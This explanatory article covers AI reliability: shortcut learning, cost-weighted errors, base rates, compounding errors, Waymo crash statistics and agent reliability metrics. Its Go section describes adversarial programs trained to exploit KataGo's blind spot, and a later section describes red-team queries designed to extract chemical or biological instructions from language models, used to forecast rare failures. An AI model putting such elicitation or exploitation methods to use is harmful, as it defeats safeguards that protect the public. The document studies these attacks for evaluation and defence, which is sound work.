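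Image models that score almost the same on a benchmark can also differ much more on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. They found no reliable correlation between the two scores. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data are often linearly related across models that differ widely, but these copies were nearly tied on the ordinary test. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

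In the factory example, a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible score, because a model that looks for cracks scores lower than one that reads brightness. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, but nothing in the training or the test selects for it. Developers can then often remove the shortcut without losing accuracy, as McCoy and colleagues did by adding examples to BERT's training data. To detect the shortcut, however, they have to run a test that isn't part of the ordinary score.

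### How to look for shortcuts

**Removing the needed input** is often the easiest check, but the result can depend on the instructions. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. A check that asks for guesses can therefore miss some shortcuts. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a tougher version, in which benchmark makers train a text-only model on some of the test questions and test it on the rest. On one benchmark built from templates, this training raised a text-only model's score by 17.9 points. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, also removes the question and leaves the image and the answer options.

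A high score without the image shows that a model can pass the test that way, but the model may still use the image when it has one. A low score rules out giveaways in the text, but the image itself may contain some, such as the signs of a particular hospital in an X-ray. Developers who use the test to judge training face another problem, because an improvement that depends on seeing images may not have been learned from them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a model extra training on geometry problems with the diagrams removed. The model made more than half the gain that training with diagrams produced, but only when it had the diagrams during the test.

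Altering a cue can show whether success depends on it. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the researchers controlled for odour. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) describes a similar test of reading systems that had slightly outscored people in 2018. Researchers added a confusing but irrelevant sentence to each passage, and the systems' scores fell while people did as well as before.

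Another test is to change the evidence but keep the cue. In 40 of their medical questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. A model that did not use the images would have kept its old answers and got nearly everything wrong, so GPT-5 was using many of the new images. The team acknowledges that some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

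**Contrasting pairs** can test whether a system relies on a suspected cue. The two items in a pair share the cue but have different answers. A system that relies on the cue gives both the same answer and never gets a whole pair right, whereas coin tosses would get a quarter of the pairs right. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) uses a related design, in which a model must choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for one medical image. It concludes that four models with excellent results on ordinary medical questions may not correctly understand the images. Such pairs can introduce new shortcuts if the wrong item is implausible. HANS excludes sentences like "The book read the student" for this reason.

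Researchers can inspect what a model uses to reach its answers. Zech and colleagues mapped the image regions that identified an X-ray as the NIH's. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient. But on average 36 of the 49 regions in an image were enough to identify the source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how researchers sorted the 100 BERT models by their internal weights. The resulting groups nearly matched the division between models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words.

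A model's own explanation is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image often described one in detail and reasoned from it, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images.

All these checks work best when somebody already suspects a particular cue. Removing a known cue from the data can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if benchmark makers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two answers.

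### When a shortcut may be acceptable

People use shortcuts too. Students can pass a multiple-choice exam by memorising a chapter, and McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. But people can often answer correctly when a shortcut fails. On a sample of HANS, paid workers averaged 76 per cent and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The workers scored 75 per cent on the pairs where the word-matching rule worked and 77 per cent where it misled, so something other than the rule must have caused their mistakes.

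A model can use a method that people would not use without relying on a shortcut. Fodor describes language models that predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than experts did, even when researchers had trained them on articles with the letters in reverse order. He concludes that the models do not rely on the features people use. That seems right, but reversing the letters keeps every pattern in the text, so the result gives no particular reason to expect the models to fail on new studies.

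A system that relies on a cue will be right 99.9 per cent of the time if the cue matches the answer that often in use. Whether that is good enough depends on when the cue appears and what the user already knows. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, and this might work at every hospital. But it would miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet and need the diagnosis most. The hospital cue is of little use because a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital the patient is in.

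The lamp would fail as a cue even at the original factory. The inspectors turned to the brighter lamp because they had already found a crack, so the cue would disappear once the system replaced them.

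## What the remaining errors cost

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. A model loses one mark for missing a collapsed lung in an emergency patient, and one mark for reporting a collapsed lung in a healthy patient. The first error may kill somebody, while the second may only lead a doctor to look at the X-ray again. Even if a hospital knew that a model would be 99.9 per cent accurate on the hospital's own patients, it would still need to know what happens in the other 0.1 per cent of cases.

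### Ten errors of unequal cost

The standard way to account for this is to calculate the expected loss, which is the average cost per case. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, the expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

When every error costs 1 and every right answer costs nothing, $L$ is simply the error rate.

Suppose two systems each make ten errors in 10,000 cases. All ten of system A's errors cost 1. Nine of system B's errors cost 1 and the tenth costs 10,000. Their expected losses are

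$$L_A = \frac{10}{10{,}000} \times 1 = 0.001$$

$$L_B = \frac{9}{10{,}000} \times 1 + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 1.0009$$

Both systems are 99.9 per cent accurate, but B costs about 1,000 times as much to use.

The consequences of errors are often this uneven. Suppose an office uses software to read handwritten amounts on forms. Misreading the last digit of £1,000.01 as a 7 would put the office out by six pence, while the same mistake with the first digit would put it out by £6,000, even though MNIST would count each as one misread 1.

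Developers who work only to raise accuracy have no reason to fix the expensive error first. If they remove five of B's cheap errors, its accuracy rises to 99.95 per cent and its total cost over the 10,000 cases falls from 10,009 to 10,004. If they remove only the expensive error, its accuracy rises to 99.91 per cent, but the total cost falls to 9.

Costs also affect which answer a system should give. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a disease with probability $p$, a missed case costs $m$ and a false alarm costs $f$. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice on average when $pm > (1-p)f$, that is, when

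$$p > \frac{f}{f + m}$$

If missing a case of a disease does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the model should flag any patient whose chance of having the disease is above one in a thousand. A model that maximises accuracy would flag only patients who are more likely than not to have it, so it would not flag a patient with a 10 per cent chance of being ill.

Somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters, and people will disagree, especially when those who decide are not those who would suffer from the errors. Using accuracy doesn't avoid this judgement, because it treats all errors as equally serious. A developer can at least sort the errors by severity, as Vasudevan and colleagues did when they separated an image model's "major" mistakes from its minor ones.

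### When the condition is rare

Suppose a clinic tests ten million people for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test gives the right result for 99.9 per cent of sick people and 99.9 per cent of healthy people.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 999 | 9,999 | 10,998 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,002 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 999 of the 10,998 alarms are true, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

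$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.999 \times 0.0001}{0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.091$$

The test rarely flags a healthy person as sick, but there are 9,999 healthy people for every sick one, so false alarms outnumber correct ones by ten to one.

A program that always answered "no" would be wrong about only the 1,000 sick people, which makes it 99.99 per cent accurate. The real test makes 10,000 errors and is 99.9 per cent accurate, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would place it below the program that never finds a case.

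Expected loss gives a more sensible ranking. Among the ten million people, the test misses one case and raises 9,999 false alarms, while the program that always outputs "no" misses 1,000 cases. The test is therefore better if a missed case does more harm than about ten false alarms, which is likely for any serious, treatable disease.

A benchmark can hide this problem if it includes similar numbers of sick and healthy patients. If half the patients were sick, the same test would still score 99.9 per cent, and 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be true. A buyer who expected the alarms to be as reliable in the clinic would be badly wrong, even though the test would be as accurate for both sick and healthy patients as it was on the benchmark.

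An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time can still be useful, because it raises a person's probability of being sick from 0.01 per cent to 9 per cent, which may justify a second test. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 99 per cent of the people who get two alarms are sick. But if the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as an old scar that looks like a tumour, repeating the same test may produce the same false alarms.

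### Many steps in a row

Some jobs require a system to get many steps right in succession. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, the system gets each one right with probability $a$, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. The probability that the whole job succeeds is

$$a^n \approx e^{-n(1-a)}$$

With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it needs an accuracy per step of $0.99^{1/1000}$, or about 99.999 per cent, which is roughly one error in 100,000 steps.

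| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

This calculation is often too pessimistic, because people and machines can notice mistakes and correct them. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually finds out when the program fails to run. If a check catches 90 per cent of a system's errors and the system then gets those steps right, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000. The 1,000-step job then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent. If the check catches 99 per cent of errors, the job succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

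Another method is to run three copies of a system and take the majority answer at each step. If their errors are independent, at least two copies are wrong with probability

$$3(1-a)^2 a + (1-a)^3 \approx 0.000003$$

when $a$ is 99.9 per cent. The job would then succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. Copies of one system tend to fail on the same difficult cases, however. If one in ten of each copy's errors comes from a difficulty that defeats all three, the success rate is only about 90 per cent.

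An and colleagues had convolutional networks vote on the digits in MNIST. Such networks get more than 99 per cent of the images right, so if three of them made independent errors, a majority vote should leave at most about three mistakes in 10,000. The actual vote left 13. The networks' errors overlap because some images are hard for all of them and some have the wrong label.

Correlated errors can also make a long job more likely to succeed. Suppose a system fails at every step of one job in a thousand, perhaps because it misunderstood the instructions, and makes no errors in the others. Its accuracy per step is 99.9 per cent, and 99.9 per cent of its jobs succeed. At the other extreme, a system that makes exactly one error in each 1,000-step job has the same accuracy per step but never succeeds. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to success on long jobs unless developers also know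 how the errors cluster and how many the system can repair. Some tests of AI agents now measure the success rate directly by running whole jobs repeatedly.

### How reliable are drivers and surgeons?

Alyssa Vance argued in 2022 that the need for reliability was the main reason self-driving cars had progressed much more slowly than image and text models. Vance wrote that benchmarks measure models' average performance, while driving, surgery and many other jobs require a machine to match people's worst-case performance.

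Vance supported this with rough estimates of how reliable people are. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, the rate of fatal decisions is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

One error in 10 billion is a reliability of 99.99999999 per cent. (Vance writes one nine too many here and in a similar figure for airline pilots.) For surgery, Vance started from one death per 300,000 cosmetic operations on healthy patients and assumed 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation. That gives one fatal mistake in 60 million chances, or 99.999998 per cent reliability.

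By comparison, the top models on MNIST reach about 99.9 per cent, and the AI safety group Redwood Research reached about 99.997 per cent with a text model. Vance concluded that human drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good model, and was confident that no reasonable correction to the estimates would close the gap.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed 100 decisions per mile. At one decision per mile, the fatal error rate is one in 100 million decisions. At 10,000 per mile, counting every small movement of the wheel, it is one in a trillion. This adds four nines to the human driver's calculated accuracy, although the driving and the deaths are the same. Deaths per mile, or per operation, would be a better measure because they don't depend on what counts as a decision.

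The comparison also counts errors differently. Every wrong answer on MNIST is an error, but Vance's estimate for drivers counts a decision as wrong only if somebody dies. Drivers often miss a sign or misjudge a gap, and usually nothing happens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, puts the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, which presumably means a crash. That is 250 times the rate of deaths, and at 100 decisions per mile it would be one mistake in 40 million decisions.

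Misreading one image doesn't necessarily cause a crash either. A car's cameras take many pictures of the same pedestrian, and a mistake on one may not matter if the car reads the next correctly. Human drivers and surgeons have similar protection. Seat belts save drivers who have made a bad decision, other drivers brake to avoid them, and a surgeon's team may notice a mistake in time. The low death rates reflect all of these together, and it isn't clear how much is due to the individual driver or surgeon.

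MNIST is also a poor test of the limits of what models can do. Vance acknowledged that a handful of its images are ambiguous, and because some of its labels are wrong, even a perfect reader would score only about 99.9 per cent. A model that scores 99.9 per cent may therefore be no worse than a person at reading digits, let alone five orders of magnitude worse.

We can learn almost nothing from a test with 10,000 images about an event that happens once in 100 million miles, so a system that looks nearly perfect on the test may still be far too dangerous to drive a car. We have to measure that danger some other way. Waymo's driverless taxis now have a crash record, which is much more informative than an estimate of the risk per decision.

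### The "march of nines"

Vance also suggested that each further nine of reliability typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, made the same claim to Patel in October 2025 and called the process "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there.

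If this is right, and $w$ is the number of equal units of work completed, the error rate is

$$e(w) = 10^{-w}$$

If each unit of work cuts a system's errors tenfold, the first unit takes it to 90 per cent accuracy, the second adds nine percentage points and the fourth adds only 0.09. A graph of accuracy would look almost flat after the third unit, even though errors were still falling tenfold each time. If the job needs 99.9999 per cent accuracy, the engineers are only halfway there at 99.9 per cent, though the system seems almost finished.

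Karpathy's claim is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it. He wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, so each could have taken about 30 months or about 20. There is also reason to expect later nines to be harder, because engineers usually have to see a failure before they can fix it. Collecting 100 failures takes about 100,000 miles of driving when a car fails once every 1,000 miles, and about a million when it fails once every 10,000.

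Larger fleets, simulation and better models can offset this, so the work needed for each additional nine of reliability could rise or fall over time. Patel suggested that modern models already have much of the general perception that self-driving teams once had to build, which should make other uses of AI quicker to deploy. Karpathy agreed only in part, because he thought the models still had many gaps.

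He also limited the claim to work in which failures have serious consequences, such as software that handles personal data, where one mistake could expose the records of hundreds of millions of people. He excluded much casual programming because the programmer can try again. A fast system may also make its first serious mistake sooner than a person would. If it makes decisions a hundred times as quickly as a human and is equally reliable per decision, a mistake that a person makes every seven years will happen about once a month.

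### Average and worst case in Go

Vance's figures for human drivers are averages, despite the term "worst-case". One death per 100 million miles is a rate over all drivers, including drunk ones, and expected loss can account for it by weighting deaths very heavily. A true worst case is the system's result in the situation where it does worst, however rare that situation is. Average and worst-case results can differ greatly, as researchers discovered with programs that play the board game Go.

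Go programs are very strong in ordinary games. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) says observers had thought even one win would be a success for him.

Yet KataGo loses badly to some much weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs.

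It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions in which KataGo failed to protect a large, ring-shaped group of its own stones. KataGo did somewhat better when it searched more positions before each move, but even at about ten million positions per move it lost 72 per cent of the games. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs without help from a computer.

To state the difference precisely, let $w(x)$ be the probability that KataGo beats opponent $x$, and let $p(x)$ be how often it meets that opponent. Then

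$$\text{average} = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_x w(x)$$

KataGo's average win rate against human players who play normally is close to 100 per cent. A single opponent that beats it 97 per cent of the time shows that its worst-case win rate is 3 per cent or lower. Another million wins against ordinary players would raise the average slightly but would not change the worst case.

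KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the known attack to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others by training new opponents against each repaired program. For the second repair, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design.

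| Repair | New opponent's win rate | Search steps per move by the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

All three programs still lost often, even with far more search than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. The repairs had some effect. A separate opponent trained from an earlier starting point beat the second program 81 per cent of the time at 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent of the time at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack was also easy, but a slightly different attack then worked, usually another version of the ring. KataGo's developer made the same point in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, noting that two attacks with different names both targeted a ring-shaped group.

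Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Its opponent always has the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit or defend against them. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could practise against.

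*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later network design, which combines two types of network, reduced the ring attack's average success rate from about 70 to 24 per cent. Earlier repairs also worked against existing attacks, so the harder test is whether this design holds up against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still lists such exploits among the known imperfections of superhuman programs. It also notes that an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn.

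Someone who wants a strong practice partner can judge KataGo by its average performance, since few opponents play in this strange way by accident. The worst case matters when somebody gains from making a system fail. If the office's software pays out whatever amount it reads, a fraudster can experiment until they find a way of writing a 1 that the software reads as a 7, then use it on every form. The software might then misread nearly every 1 from the fraudster, even if it misreads only one digit in a thousand from everyone else.

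## Measuring errors that are too rare for a test set

A system with a perfect test score can still make errors. The score only puts an upper bound on how often the system is likely to fail on cases like those in the test.

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability $p$, and its failures are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record rules out $p$ with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that a clean record can't rule out satisfies

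$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a system makes no errors on n test items, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most 3/n. A system with no errors on 10,000 items could therefore still have an error rate of 3 in 10,000, or an accuracy of 99.97 per cent. At that rate, it would make about 300 errors in a million cases.

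The same formula gives the number of failure-free cases needed to support a claim. A system with failure rate $p$ fails $np$ times on average in $n$ cases, and a run without failures rules out that rate only when $np$ is at least about three. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million cases in a row without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so testers need over 50% more cases to support the same claim.

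### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If $R$ is the probability of driving a mile without a failure and $C$ is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $R$ is 0.9999999891. With $C$ at 95 per cent, $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

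That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two harder questions.

| What the miles must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
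| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the margin of error on a count. For $x$ deaths, the relative margin is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so an estimate within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would need even more miles, because its deaths would be rarer. (The third row also allows a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement.)

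Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They suggested adding simulations and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has since collected the miles by running a taxi service. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. In the table, a serious crash is one that killed or seriously injured anyone, whether or not they were in the Waymo car.

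| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
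| All | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark, a 95 per cent reduction. This implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent if the benchmark is right.

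The zeros in three cities are not equally informative. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same distance, far more than the three the rule requires. In Atlanta, they would have had only about two, and none about 15 per cent of the time, so the "100 per cent reduction" there is weak evidence by itself.

The result depends heavily on how the human benchmark is built. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Waymo then weights these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.

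Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the human rate also requires counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse, yet its crash rate would look twice as high if the human rate were based on crashes.

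Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that federal researchers estimate go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious crashes, so the adjustment can't have inflated the 95 per cent reduction in those crashes.

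*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the analysis, published in a peer-reviewed journal. It covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and also found significantly fewer serious crashes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less common, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers. The improvement varies by crash type. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below the benchmark.

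Much of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, and Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, published one in July 2026. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

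Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because minor crashes may have fallen less than injury crashes, and the studies may have used different benchmarks. Both favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage depends on which crashes the researchers count and which drivers they compare it with. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's.

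Fatal crashes are still too rare to assess. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just reach the rule of three's threshold.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Its cars drove on city streets that the company had already mapped, in places without much snow, and they could ask a human for advice in unusual situations. The record combines miles driven by many versions of the software. A new version might be better or worse, and it would take millions of miles to find out from crashes alone.

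### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send the deployed models billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of failures that did not occur in testing.

A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. If testers ask the same question 1,000 times, it may misbehave twice. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, so a test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high the top probabilities will be in a much larger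 set of queries.

It draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extreme values. In that tail, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially:

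$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the left-hand side is $-\ln n$, so $\psi_n$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. In terms of the elicitation probability $p_n$ at that score, the relation is

$$-\ln p_n \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

with positive constants $c$ and $k$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

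Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

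To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances to try to get instructions from a model. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

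A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

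Small probabilities also add up. The chance of at least one failure when $n$ people each send one query is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. A million queries with a one-in-a-million probability each give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, although no single query is especially risky.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will change their approach if the first attempt fails, which breaks this assumption. The fit also depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot, and a small test may not sample far enough into the tail for the relationship to be linear.

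The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies an alternative, importance sampling, in which researchers search for inputs that cause the rare output and then adjust the estimate to account for the search. The paper tests this only on small models.

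### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks, can succeed on one run and fail on the next even when the task is the same. If an agent succeeds on each run with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then over $k$ runs

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a pass@5 of 99 per cent but a pass^5 of only 8 per cent.

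The first measure makes sense when somebody can easily pick out the successful attempt, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It is misleading for an agent that handles airline refunds, because the agent usually gets one attempt per customer and the airline needs it to be right for every customer.

The two measures also distinguish agents with the same average accuracy. Suppose agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the others, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task.

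| | One run | At least once in five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The owner of agent A can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, but agent B might fail at any task.

Five successful runs of one task are still weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a success rate of only 55 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. This figure comes from the exact equation behind the approximation $3/n$, which is too rough for so few runs.

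### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. They drew on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to identify four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with 12 scores between 0 and 1.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Its main measure is outcome consistency:

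$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1 - 4s_t(1 - s_t)\bigr]$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, and $s_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. Agent A would score 1. If agent B solved every task in exactly three runs out of five, it would score 0.04. Chance raises low scores somewhat, so with five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0. Other measures of consistency compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

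To measure robustness, the researchers divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. They change the conditions by making tools fail, reformatting data such as dates, or rewording the instructions without altering their meaning.

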